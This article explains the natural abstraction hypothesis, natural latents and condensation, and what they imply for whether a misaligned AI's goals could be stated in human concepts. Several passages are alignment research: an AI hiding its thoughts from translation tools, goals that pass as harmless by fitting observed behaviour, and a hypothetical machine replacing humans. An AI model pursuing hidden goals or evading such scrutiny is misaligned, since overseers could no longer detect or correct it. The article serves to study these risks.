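# Natural abstractions and how alien an AI's goals can be

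## The question and the argument behind it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence pursue the goals its developers intend. Much of the concern in the field is about systems that come out of training with some other goal. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips. No human shares that goal, but anyone can state it in a few words. Another system might try to increase some quantity for which people have no word or concept, so that an observer could watch it for years and know only that it had some goal. Whether training could produce such a goal depends on how similarly different minds divide the world into concepts.

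The main reason to doubt that an AI's goals could be alien is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis is roughly that a wide range of learners in our world end up with much the same concepts that people have. An AI with the wrong goal must still represent that goal using some concepts, and if the hypothesis is right, those concepts are probably familiar to us.

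### Three senses of "alien"

In this debate, the word "alien" covers three different properties. A goal is untranslatable if no statement in human concepts, however long, captures it. It is unwieldy if a correct statement exists but is too long for anyone to write, read or check. It is merely bizarre if a short, accurate statement exists but what it describes strikes us as worthless or appalling.

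Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used paperclips as an example of a goal that is "something completely arbitrary", to illustrate that intelligence need not bring human motives with it. In *Squiggle Maximizer*, LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on the same thought experiment, the machine's values "can be completely alien to ours", though what it values is the number of paperclips. The entry explains that the name changed because many readers took the story to be about people who ask for paperclips and get them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since said that he meant a machine whose makers gave it a different goal and whose internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary from outside. The new name refers to tiny molecular shapes that the makers did not ask for. These squiggles are a little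 further from everyday thought than paperclips, but a person can still draw one.

The natural abstraction hypothesis bears on untranslatable and unwieldy goals. It gives no reassurance about bizarre ones, since an AI could share all our concepts and still have the goal of making paperclips or killing us. So it helps to call a goal "alien" only if people cannot state it in human concepts both accurately and at a usable length, and to call any other goal "expressible", however harmful it is. "Human concepts" must include those that people could learn. Someone raised on a coral atoll may have no concept of snow but would form one within a minute of seeing it, so a goal about snow should not count as alien to that person.

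Expressibility matters because people can look for a goal they can state, either by writing tests for it or by searching a network's internal activity for signs of it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) raises the worry that a system thinking in very strange terms could easily hide its thoughts from us, and that an agent might suddenly develop new conceptual structures that break a tool that had translated its thoughts well until then. Not everyone finds this decisive. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that alien motivations are a real problem in systems that pursue long-term outcomes and optimize for them extremely hard, but denies that developers need to build such systems. This dispute is about how much harm an alien goal would do, which is a separate question from how likely alien goals are.

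### Goal concepts, ontologies and abstractions

In this literature, an ontology is the set of concepts a mind uses to model the world. A goal concept is the internal variable, or feature, that defines what a system is trying to achieve. It is distinct from how the system pursues that goal. For example, two chess programs may search for moves by quite different methods while both aim at checkmate.

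The diamond maximizer shows how the two terms connect. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, poses the problem of writing a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given unlimited computing power. Diamond is a deliberately easy choice because it seems to have a precise definition (carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms). But suppose that the machine's model of the world has no variable for "carbon atom" and instead tracks, say, the density of electrons at each point in space. Its goal would then have to be defined as some pattern in electron density. That pattern might pick out exactly what we call diamond, or it might pick out a similar category that matches ours for every stone in a jeweler's window but also includes things on other planets that we wouldn't call diamond.

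An abstraction is a summary of part of the world that keeps what is useful for prediction and drops the rest. Wentworth, in a set of slides, describes it as summarizing the information in some chunk of the world that is relevant "far away". A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, all rattling about, and to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do one needs a single number, the gear's angle of rotation. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, the example is the water bottle on the table: about six numbers fix its position and orientation, although it holds something like a mole of particles. (The interviewer points out that one also needs to know whether the lid is open. That adds a few more.)

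Wentworth's programme relies most on the example of a gas in a closed box. Molecules collide, and each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box are still useful for prediction. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of his research, stresses that this holds for a human, an alien or a superintelligence alike, because no real observer knows the starting positions perfectly and the collisions amplify any error. These quantities summarise the gas well because of how the gas behaves, so a mind with a quite different internal design would do no better by tracking something else.

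### The hypothesis and its sub-claims

Wentworth splits the natural abstraction hypothesis into three sub-claims, which can fail separately:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system itself carries all the information that matters far away.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners, with different designs, find and use approximately the same summaries.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.

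He regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions. One could test them by simulating a realistic system in detail, computing which information survives at a distance, and checking whether the result is small and whether a person would recognize it. Convergence is partly a mathematical question, to be addressed by theorems about which learners pick up which summaries. The most developed mathematics so far concerns natural latents, which are variables that one can recover from several parts of a system separately and that account for what those parts have in common. He considers the programme unfinished. *The Plan* lists among the open problems how minds represent the information in a summary, what laws connect one summary to another, and nearly everything about how structure in the world ends up as structure in a trained network.

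One argument for the hypothesis is based on how quickly children learn words. If a picture is a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures. Every way of sorting them into apples and non-apples is a candidate meaning for "apple", so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) candidates. A learner with no head start would need on the order of 2^1,000,000 labeled pictures to single one out, but babies, as Wentworth remarks on AXRP, manage with one or two. They must start with a strong prior sense of which groupings are worth a word, and natural abstractions would explain where that sense comes from. The argument shows that people share a short list of candidate concepts. It is weaker evidence that the list comes from the structure of the world, because the same facts could be explained by the brain and evolutionary past that humans share and machines lack.

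### The argument

With these terms in place the argument about wrong goals is short.

1. Capable learners in the same world converge on shared concepts, and people are among those learners.
2. A learner's goal consists of concepts that the learner has.
3. So even a wrong goal consists of shared concepts, and people could state and understand it.

AISafety.info, a site of introductory explanations, comes close to drawing this conclusion. It takes the hypothesis to imply that even a very powerful AI would do all its thinking in concepts people can understand, and an AI's goals are part of its thinking. The result seems comforting, but each step needs more support than it appears to.

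Premise 1 requires that we have all of the machine's concepts, which does not follow from the machine having all of ours. In 2021 Wentworth wrote that the low-dimensional summaries are "exactly" the concepts people typically use, which would mean that humans already use all the natural ones. His slides make the weaker claim that most human concepts work this way, which is compatible with any number of equally natural concepts that no human has ever had. A commenter under Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), correctly observes that an AI whose ontology contained ours and more could still understand what we want. That would help people give it instructions, but it would not help if the AI's own goal were based on concepts we lack.

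Premise 1 also needs the agreement between human and machine concepts to survive changes in architecture, training pressure or strength of optimization, or else a reason to think that the machines in question will never undergo such changes. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay of May 2026, proposes that minds converge on concepts the way sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs converged on a body shape, because similar pressures acted on them in a similar environment. But the shark's shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like it. On this view, the agreement between human and machine concepts may be real and easy to measure, yet disappear when one of those conditions changes.

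The agreement also has to be internal, because two systems can make identical predictions by entirely different means. On AXRP, Wentworth gives the extreme case of a strategy that encrypts everything on the way in and decrypts it on the way out, with what looks like pure noise in between. It behaves optimally, but nothing inside it resembles a concept, so good performance alone does not establish premise 1. Wentworth expects that the premise also requires some pressure toward solutions that tolerate small changes in the data or in the network's own parameters, which the encrypted strategy presumably would not.

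Premise 2 is trivially true in one sense, because a system cannot aim at something it has no way of registering. In the discussion under Wentworth's 2024 post, a commenter thinks that a smart AI could simply work out what humans mean. Wentworth replies that if we ask an AI to improve a company in a way that people would accept after long deliberation, it still understands that goal in its own terms, including what the company is and what counts as accepting. But the premise supports the conclusion only if the goal draws on the same concepts that the machine shares with us. Another participant in that discussion distinguishes an AI that can predict how things score by human concepts from an AI whose goal is to make them score well. A system may have an excellent model of human kindness and use it to predict what people will say, while its goal is based on something else it represents. Premise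 2 also assumes that the system has a definite goal, but a trained network may turn out to contain a patchwork of habits, with no single variable that could be called its goal concept.

Even if both premises hold as strongly as the argument requires, the conclusion does not follow, because people may not be able to understand a goal made of familiar parts. If a machine's goal were a weighted sum of fifty thousand features, each one recognizable, nobody could tell what the machine wanted by reading the list. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, that goals combine shared concepts in a reasonably compact way, and the natural abstraction hypothesis does not provide it.

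### Yudkowsky and Wentworth

The best-known denial of premise 1 is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's numbered list of reasons why advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In item 33, he writes that the AI does not have thoughts made of the same concepts as ours and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He writes that nobody knows what it is thinking, and he gives two reasons. Its matrices of numbers are opaque, and their contents, if we could see them, would very likely include "nothing that would translate well into comprehensible human thinking". Better tools for looking inside the model would solve the first problem, but if he is right, even perfect tools would not solve the second.

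One objection is that GPT-3 learned from human writing and so should have absorbed human concepts. Yudkowsky anticipates this in item 32 of the same list. He argues that words record only the surface of human thought and that the processes beneath it appear in no dataset, so a system could imitate the words without reproducing those processes. This is a reason not to infer human-like thinking from human-sounding text, but it does not show that the thinking is alien. Item 33 itself is a prediction with no supporting argument, and it is about a model that is now several generations old.

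In a 2024 post, Wentworth tries to find the one belief which, if he changed it, would turn his overall picture into Yudkowsky's. His best guess is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he takes Yudkowsky to reject, at least "in the places which matter". He then works out what he would expect if people built superhuman goal-seeking machines and the hypothesis failed, so that human concepts had no faithful and robust translation into the machines' ontologies. Giving such a machine human values would be impossible. So would getting it to follow instructions, because their meaning could not be represented inside it. Corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction from one's makers, would also be impossible, unless the concept happened to be natural enough to survive translation into a very strange mind. A machine that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own notion of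 "humans", and would readily replace us with something that fit that notion but not ours and took fewer resources to run. Attempts to read the machine's thoughts would yield loose correlations that break down in new situations. Wentworth writes that a 99% probability of doom seems reasonable to him in such a world.

If the hypothesis holds, most human concepts do translate at moderate length, and all those technical hopes become reasonable again. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right on this point at "maybe about 10-20%."

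It is doubtful that Wentworth has identified the real disagreement. Yudkowsky replied under the post that he expected some overlap on concepts like the electron and much less on concepts that involve the mind's own workings. He thought more of the dispute was probably about whether training can aim an AI at anything in particular. Wentworth answered that they hardly differ on that point, since he doesn't expect ordinary machine-learning training to aim an AI robustly either. So neither position makes wrong goals unlikely, though the hypothesis, if true, changes what sort of wrong goal to expect.

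Wentworth asks in his post whether human concepts can be translated into the machine's terms, because he wants to know whether we could give it our goals. The argument about wrong goals concerns the opposite translation, from the machine's concepts into ours, which we would need in order to recognize a goal it already has. Both translations are easy when the two ontologies coincide, but when the machine's is larger, we may easily translate our concepts into its terms and have no hope of translating its concepts into ours.

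### Why length matters more than translatability

Wentworth says that one step of his doom story, in which translation is impossible, is oversimplified. If natural abstraction failed, he would expect a faithful translation to exist but be very long. It is therefore more useful to ask how long the translation would be than whether one exists.

Outright untranslatability is hard to come by. In the theory of computation there is a standard result about description length. Write K_A(x) for the length of the shortest description of x in a general-purpose language A, and K_B(x) for its length in another such language, B. Then there is a constant c, which depends on the two languages and not on x, such that

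K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c.

This works because one can always write an interpreter for B in A, then give the description in B. The constant c is the length of the interpreter. Minds are not programming languages, and the comparison is loose, but a similar conclusion holds for any two minds rich enough to model each other. A dictionary between them exists, and what matters is how long it is. Even a machine that modeled the whole world as quantum fields would have people and their opinions somewhere in its model, though specifying them field by field would be impractical. The result also puts no upper limit on c, so a dictionary might be too big to fit inside the machine. Wentworth interprets the claim that no translation exists "at all" in this way, since a finite mind couldn't use a dictionary too big for it to hold.

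Long translations become hard to instill well before that limit because, as Wentworth says, they would need very high precision. A description of n bits selects one of 2^n possibilities, and anyone putting a concept into a machine must get all n bits right. Suppose that training sets each bit correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others. A 100-bit translation would then be entirely correct about 90% of the time, and a 10,000-bit translation about once in 22,000 attempts. Real errors are not independent, and many would do no harm, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the required precision grows with length.

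In the other direction, from the machine's goal to a human reader, the limit is how much people can understand. That depends on how the goal's description is structured as well as its length. A tax code runs to thousands of pages, but accountants use it every day because any one question depends on only a few of them. A goal that took as long to state might be usable if it were structured that way, but not if every clause modified every other. There is no sharp line between these cases, so whether a goal is expressible will sometimes be a matter of degree.

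People will also summarize an unwieldy goal, settling on a short description that fits all the behavior they have seen. If the machine's goal is "diamond, except under these 900,000 conditions", and none of the conditions has come up yet, then "diamond" will fit perfectly, and people will mistake an alien goal for an expressible one.

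## When one mind's concepts translate into another's

Any two minds rich enough to model each other have some way to translate between their concepts, but this does not tie a particular concept in one mind to any particular concept in the other. Under narrower assumptions, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a more specific result about when an agent can be sure that one of its concepts is a function of the concepts another agent already uses. If it is, anyone who knows the values of the other agent's concepts could work out the value of this one.

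Two minds can make identical predictions without having similar concepts, a point that goes back to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Wentworth and Lorell start from this problem, but they think concepts converge a good deal in practice. As evidence, they cite how quickly babies learn words and the fact that engineers can often merge separately trained neural networks. They want to know what would guarantee this convergence.

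### Mediation and redundancy

Call the two agents Alice and Bob. Each has a probabilistic model of the same environment, and the theorem concerns two pieces of that environment, X1 and X2. These might be two regions of a gas, or one scene at two different times. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values of X1 and X2. They may disagree about everything else in the world, and they may explain X1 and X2 by completely different latent variables. (A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers in order to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the bias of a die that someone keeps rolling.)

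A latent variable L mediates between X1 and X2 if it accounts for everything they have to do with each other. Someone who knows L learns nothing more about X2 by looking at X1:

P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L).

A loaded die is a standard example. A run of sixes is a reason to expect another six, unless the observer already knows the die's bias, in which case earlier rolls don't help predict the next one.

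A latent variable is redundant if X1 alone is enough to work out its value, and X2 alone is enough too. The usual way to write this uses entropy, H, which is the average number of bits of information that an observer lacks about a variable. H(L | X1) is the number still lacking after a look at X1, and redundancy requires

H(L | X1) = 0 and H(L | X2) = 0.

The color of a bicycle is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any one patch would do.

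A variable can easily have one property without the other. A complete record of X1 mediates, because anyone who has it can learn nothing more from X1. A constant is redundant, because its value is known without looking at X1 or X2. A natural latent has both properties. It must contain all the information that X1 and X2 share in order to mediate, and nothing that is missing from either in order to be redundant.

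The temperature of the gas in Wentworth's closed box comes close to this. Let X1 and X2 be the detailed states of two regions some distance apart, each containing a great many molecules. Temperature is redundant because measuring it in either region gives almost exactly the same value. It also mediates because collisions have scrambled nearly everything else, so once the temperature is known, the exact motions in one region don't help predict those in the other.

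Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X1 and X2 each determine the same quantity and are independent given that quantity. Suppose that X1 and X2 are single fair bits that agree nine times out of ten. The only quantity that both bits determine is a constant, and a constant does not explain why they usually agree. Alice would not get close to a natural latent by using either X1 itself or a constant. X1 mediates perfectly, but an observer who sees only X2 lacks 0.47 bits of information about it. A constant is perfectly redundant, but it leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained.

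### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's central result, which they call "mediator determines redund", is that if M mediates between X1 and X2, and R is redundant across them, then M determines R:

H(R | M) = 0.

Intuitively, M must contain everything that X1 and X2 share. Both contain R, so M must contain R too.

Because R is redundant, one can compute it from X1 by some rule f1 and from X2 by some rule f2, and the two results are always equal. Given any value of M, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are too. But if two independent quantities are always equal, neither can vary. (Two independent fair coins disagree half the time.) So for each value of M, R has only one possible value.

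Real variables satisfy these conditions approximately at best. Let ε_med be the information in bits that X1 and X2 still share given M, and let ε_red be the entropy of R that remains after seeing only one of them. Then

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias Carol does not know. She regards every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X1 and X2, and the bias mediates between them exactly. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second batch almost always has the same median unless the coin is close to fair.

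The redundancy error comes to about 0.058 bits. A rough estimate gives much the same figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. Carol gives that a probability of about 0.06, and in that case she lacks about one bit. With ε_med = 0 and ε_red ≈ 0.058, the theorem gives a bound of about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows the bias therefore lacks at most 0.12 bits, on average, about a median that would otherwise be worth a full bit. (One can halve the bound by tracking the error for each batch separately, because the first batch contributes none.)

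The coin also shows two limits of the result. Although the bias nearly determines the median, the median isn't enough to recover the bias, since coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 will almost always give the same median. And nearly all the remaining uncertainty about the median comes from coins that are almost fair, so a small average error would understate the error for someone who dealt mostly with those coins.

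### Why only natural latents carry a guarantee

Suppose that Alice's latent is natural, and therefore redundant. The theorem assumes that each agent's latents fully explain how X1 and X2 are related, so Bob's latent mediates. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's, and she doesn't need to know anything about how his mind works to conclude this. The argument does depend on their agreement about predictions. Bob could also compute Alice's latent from X1, and because he assigns the same probabilities as she does, it is redundant in his model too.

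The converse also holds, and its proof is shorter. If Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of every possible Bob's latent, it must be a function of the latent of a Bob who uses X1 itself, which trivially mediates, and of another who uses X2. Her latent can therefore be computed from X1 alone and from X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition. It already mediates by assumption, so it is natural. Both directions of the result still hold when there are small errors in mediation and redundancy.

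Those two Bobs are extreme cases. No mind with limited memory would store all of X1 if X1 were, say, a region of gas. If Alice knew that Bob's brain was much like hers, she could reasonably expect many more of her concepts to translate than the theorem covers. So a concept that is not natural may still translate, depending on what the other mind is like.

When both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other, so they contain the same information, even if the agents name them differently. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to help their concepts carry over into future theories. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and its concepts were natural latents over them, then any new theory that fully explains how those parts are related must still contain the old concepts in some form.

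Wentworth and Lorell have only an informal argument that minds will form natural latents in the first place. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so one would expect it in systems that must predict one part of the world from another while passing along only limited information. It is also the largest redundant variable, so one would expect it in systems whose conclusions must not depend on any single input.

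### Applying the theorem to goals

The guarantee covers Alice's concept, so applying it to goals requires care about who Alice is. If people want to give a machine one of their own goals, they are Alice, and their concept needs to be natural. Redundancy is a weak point in that case, because much of what people care about does not follow from ordinary sensor readings.

If people want to understand a goal the machine already has, the machine takes Alice's role. The guarantee then holds only if the machine's goal concept is natural over some pair of observables, the concepts people use mediate between the same pair, and people predict that pair exactly as well as the machine does.

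A goal concept can translate without being a natural latent. "Mediator determines redund" requires R to be redundant, but R does not have to mediate. Suppose a machine's goal is to keep a gas above 300 kelvin. Its goal concept, "above 300 kelvin or not", does not mediate between two regions of the gas, because it leaves out most of what they have in common. But it is a function of the temperature, so anyone with any mediator could work it out. Where a natural latent exists, only that latent and functions of it are certain to translate as goal concepts.

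Equal prediction is the requirement that a very capable AI would be most likely to break. For example, two long streams of sensor readings might look like unrelated noise to people, while a much better predictor has discovered that a hidden switch subtly affects both and that its position can be recovered from either one. The switch is then a natural latent for the machine. To people the streams are independent, so they need no latent to explain how the two are related, and they have none that carries information about the switch. Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds do not cover this case, because they allow for small failures of mediation and redundancy but assume that the agents' predictions about X1 and X2 agree exactly.

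The requirement applies only to X1 and X2, which need not include everything the agents observe. A machine could know far more chemistry than we do and still agree with us about where the chairs are, and the theorem would then cover a goal about the positions of chairs. People could also learn about the hidden switch, as the islander learns about snow, and would then predict the streams as well as the machine does. But the guarantee fails when the machine's goal is about a regularity that it can detect and people cannot, which is when we need the guarantee most.

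### A goal about the leftover bit

Even with perfect agreement about predictions, a goal concept can lie outside the shared concepts altogether. Let S, N1 and N2 be independent fair bits, and let

X1 = (S, N1) and X2 = (S, N2).

The two observables have four bits in total, counting S twice. For example, they could be readings from two thermometers at opposite ends of a building. S is whether the thermometers read warm or cold, which is the same for both because it depends on the heating. N1 is whether the last digit of the first reading is odd, and N2 is whether the last digit of the second is odd.

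S is the natural latent because either thermometer is enough to determine it, and the last digits are independent given S. The pair (S, N1) also mediates, because it is all of X1. But it isn't redundant, since someone who sees only the second thermometer still lacks a full bit about N1.

Now suppose that people use S as their latent and the machine uses (S, N1). They make identical predictions, and both latents mediate, so the case meets every assumption of the theorem. The machine's latent determines S, as the theorem guarantees, and people could give this machine goals about the heating. But suppose that the machine's own goal is to make N1 equal to 1. Then

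H(N1 | S) = 1 bit,

which is as much as someone would lack who knew nothing at all. The concept that people and the machine share gives no information about what the machine is trying to do.

Mixing the shared concept into the goal does not necessarily help. If the machine wants S and N1 to differ, its goal concept involves S. But the two bits are equally likely to match or differ whatever the value of S, so knowing S alone does not help predict whether they differ.

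These goals are not alien, however. People can read the first thermometer, and "it wants the last digit to be odd" is a short and accurate statement of the first goal. This statement refers to part of an observable without using the concept that explains how the observables are related. The goal is easy to state because X1 has only two bits and N1 is one of them. If X1 were a minute of video and N1 an intricate function of a hundred million pixel values, people could still refer to the video, but they would also have to write out the function.

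Length can be a problem for natural latents too. When H(R | M) = 0, some function takes M to R, but the theorem doesn't limit how long that function is or how hard it is to compute. Critics of Wentworth's work illustrate this with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If Alice's latent is the input to such a function and Bob's is the output, each determines the other, but nobody can translate his into hers in practice. Wentworth accepts the criticism, and *The Plan* still lists how information is represented as an open problem.

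### What the theorem repaired

Earlier versions of the theory had more basic gaps. One of the first results, the Telephone Theorem, concerns information passing along a chain, as in the children's game. If the chain is infinitely long, the only information that survives is what every link passes on perfectly. But useful abstractions don't have to survive forever. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away even though it is irrelevant in another galaxy. Another early theorem, about redundant information, required infinitely many variables. A critic who had hoped to apply it to the concept of a window objected that there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth agreed that the finite case was the one that mattered and admitted that it had turned out harder than he expected.

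Natural latents largely fix this. *Natural Latents: The Math* calls the ability to handle approximation a major piece that had been missing. The 2025 theorem applies to just two observables, with every error measured in bits.

Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser, "stochastic" kind of natural latent, which requires only that each of the three variables X1, X2 and L mediate between the other two. These are easier to look for in data. They conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is also a strict one that is about as good. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof in August 2025, but one step was invalid, and a new proof did not appear until August 2026. In the meantime, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had found an error in a related result. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon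 Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) replaced that result with a proof that measures approximation error differently. These problems don't affect the translation theorem, because it uses the strict kind of natural latent from the start.

### What remains open

The theorem takes the division of the world into X1 and X2 as given. The critics' example is a pair of particles that are always on the same side of some point. If we describe them by their two positions, we can tell from either position which side both are on, so that information is redundant. If we describe them by their center of mass and the distance between them, as physicists often do, the redundancy disappears. Similarly, someone could record the same facts about the thermometers as Y1 = (S, N1) and Y2 = N2. No information is lost, but Y1 and Y2 are independent, so S is no longer a natural latent.

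Wentworth replies that physics favors one way of dividing things up. Causes act locally, and no creature senses a mixture of five distant patches of space as a single reading. How a mind describes the inside of each patch makes no difference to what the patches share. His argument seems right for eyes and thermometers, but it is less clear that it covers everything a reasonable mind might do, since the center of mass is also a mixture of distant things. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell leave the question open and assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some division.

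Another objection is that an earlier theorem of Wentworth's described what follows if small summaries of the world exist, but didn't explain why they exist. He conceded that this was a large gap. The 2025 paper gives an exact condition for a natural latent to exist, but how often the world meets that condition is still an open question. The critic who pressed this objection expects that any definition loose enough to include windows will also include a vast number of other natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and objectives will determine which of them it uses. If so, a machine's goal might well rest on a natural abstraction that no person has ever had reason to think about. The theorem would still apply to that abstraction, provided that people could predict the relevant observables equally well, but they would have to work out the concept themselves.

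Many ordinary concepts also fit the strict definition badly. You can't tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, or from one object on the floor that there are three. Grouping the parts can help. With 1,000 rolls of a die, the error bound is poor if each roll is a separate observable, and much better if the first 500 rolls are one observable and the last 500 are another. For dogs, the observables can be two large random samples of dogs, and the latent can be what dogs in general are like. But there is no general method. Wentworth thinks that requiring a concept to be recoverable from each part alone is too strict for most everyday concepts, and that the obvious weaker condition, requiring it to be recoverable from all the parts but one, is too lax.

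The theory itself has had little experimental testing. Wentworth announced in 2021 that he would test the natural abstraction hypothesis, and two years later critics noted that no major test had taken place. He had run some simple checks on networks that recognize handwritten digits. He replied that he was trying to find the right definitions quickly, and that for the details he was still unsure about, it is hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing. That is a fair reason for delay, but there is still no direct evidence that real minds satisfy the theorem's conditions.

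Language models are the obvious place to look for such evidence, but Wentworth has warned that anyone who tries to apply this work directly to them is probably deeply confused about natural abstractions, language and agency. He wants to complete the theory of agency first. Even if he is wrong about the order, a high similarity between two networks' internal activity, which researchers can measure, would not show that the concepts mediate between parts of a system or are redundant across those parts.

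### Condensation

A different theory, Sam Eisenstat's condensation, can help with the leftover bit. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions from a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must then fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, so whatever two answers have in common should go in its own notebook. For instance, differential equations should have a separate notebook tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, because otherwise a clerk asked about both would fetch the same material twice.

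Suppose the questions are about the readings of the two thermometers, X1 and X2. If each reading has its own notebook, a question about both takes four bits, because S is written in both notebooks. Instead, S can go in one notebook with both tags, and N1 and N2 can each have their own. Then a question about either thermometer takes two bits and a question about both takes three, the fewest possible in each case. Eisenstat calls an arrangement a perfect condensation if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions.

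He proves that two perfect condensations of the same material must correspond. Each notebook in one is a function of the notebooks in the other that have at least the same tags. Suppose the machine has a notebook for N1, while people have one for whether N1 differs from S. Both condensations are perfect, and people can recover N1 from their own notebook and the one for S. So this theorem covers the machine's goal of making N1 equal to 1, unlike the theorem about natural latents. Demski points out that natural latents seem to exclude information that belongs to only one observable. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show that agreement between natural latents is a special case of agreement between condensations.

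The wider guarantee has a stricter requirement: each mind must have an organized account of everything in X1, down to the last digit. People who treat that digit as noise and keep no record of it do not have a condensation of the thermometer readings, so they get no guarantee about N1. Demski also notes that some data cannot be condensed well even approximately, and that the theory counts only the text a clerk fetches, not the work of computing an answer from it. The theory could therefore also guarantee a translation that nobody can carry out.

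It is also unclear how much of the world the theory fits. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, gives an example with sums of dice rolls and asks for less artificial ones. He doubts that a strict version of the theory suits a visual scene, where a large feature such as the position of a tree blends into smaller ones such as the shapes of its branches. Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, used the theory's scoring rule to compare ways of extracting features from small language models, including GPT-2. The rule ranked them sensibly in several tests. He has not tested the theorem itself, which would mean checking whether two high-scoring sets of features from a real network agree.

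## How far learned representations converge in practice

Nobody has yet shown that the concepts inside real networks meet the conditions of the translation theorem. More experiments have studied the looser question of whether different networks arrange the same inputs in similar ways. These experiments bear on premise 1 of the argument about wrong goals, that capable learners converge on shared concepts.

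### Two ways to measure similarity

A network turns each input into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. These coordinates can't be compared directly across two networks, because the fortieth number in one does not correspond to the fortieth in the other. Researchers therefore give both networks the same inputs and compare how the points relate to each other within each network.

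One measure is neighbor overlap. For each of n inputs, take the k nearest other inputs in network A and the k nearest in network B, and count how many appear in both lists. The score is the average share in common:

overlap = (1/n) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

It is 1 if the lists always match, and about k/n for unrelated networks.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) takes account of every pair of inputs at once. Each network gets a table with one row and one column per input, and each entry is the inner product of two points, which is large when the points lie far out in the same direction. After subtracting the row and column averages, one treats the tables K_A and K_B as two very long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

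CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ × ‖K_B‖).

This is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other.

Neighbor overlap and CKA can disagree badly. Suppose network A places four animals on a line, with the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the horse at 3 and the whale at 7. The distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. Network B has three dimensions and places the animals almost equally far apart, but in the same order of closeness. The corresponding distances are 10.01, 10.02, 10.03, 10.04, 10.06 and 10.07. Each animal's neighbors are in the same order in both networks, so neighbor overlap is 1 for any k. But in A the whale is seven times as far from the cat as the dog is, while in B it is less than 1% farther. CKA is about 0.58. With 101 items instead of four, CKA would be about 0.10 and neighbor overlap would still be 1.

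*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that every comparison of learned representations assumes a rule about which differences are only differences of description. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) ignores rotation and uniform rescaling, but it changes if one network stretches a single direction, even if a later layer undoes the stretch and the outputs stay the same. Expressing a machine's goal requires less than a high CKA, because people only need to be able to work out the value of its goal concept from their own concepts. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that a goal would be alien.

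### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its calibration

Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whatever their data and training objectives. They gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each image-caption pair, they measured how many of its 10 nearest neighbors in a vision model were also among its 10 nearest neighbors in a language model. The overlap was greater for language models that were better at language. One of their explanations is that every additional task rules out some representations, so few remain that work for a system that can do many things.

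Larger models' representations may look more similar just because the models are larger. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes two causes. When representations have many dimensions and there are few inputs, even unrelated networks get a clearly positive CKA, and wider networks get a higher one. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck.

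To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, then repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times and set a threshold τ that shuffled data would exceed only 5% of the time. If the original score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is zero.

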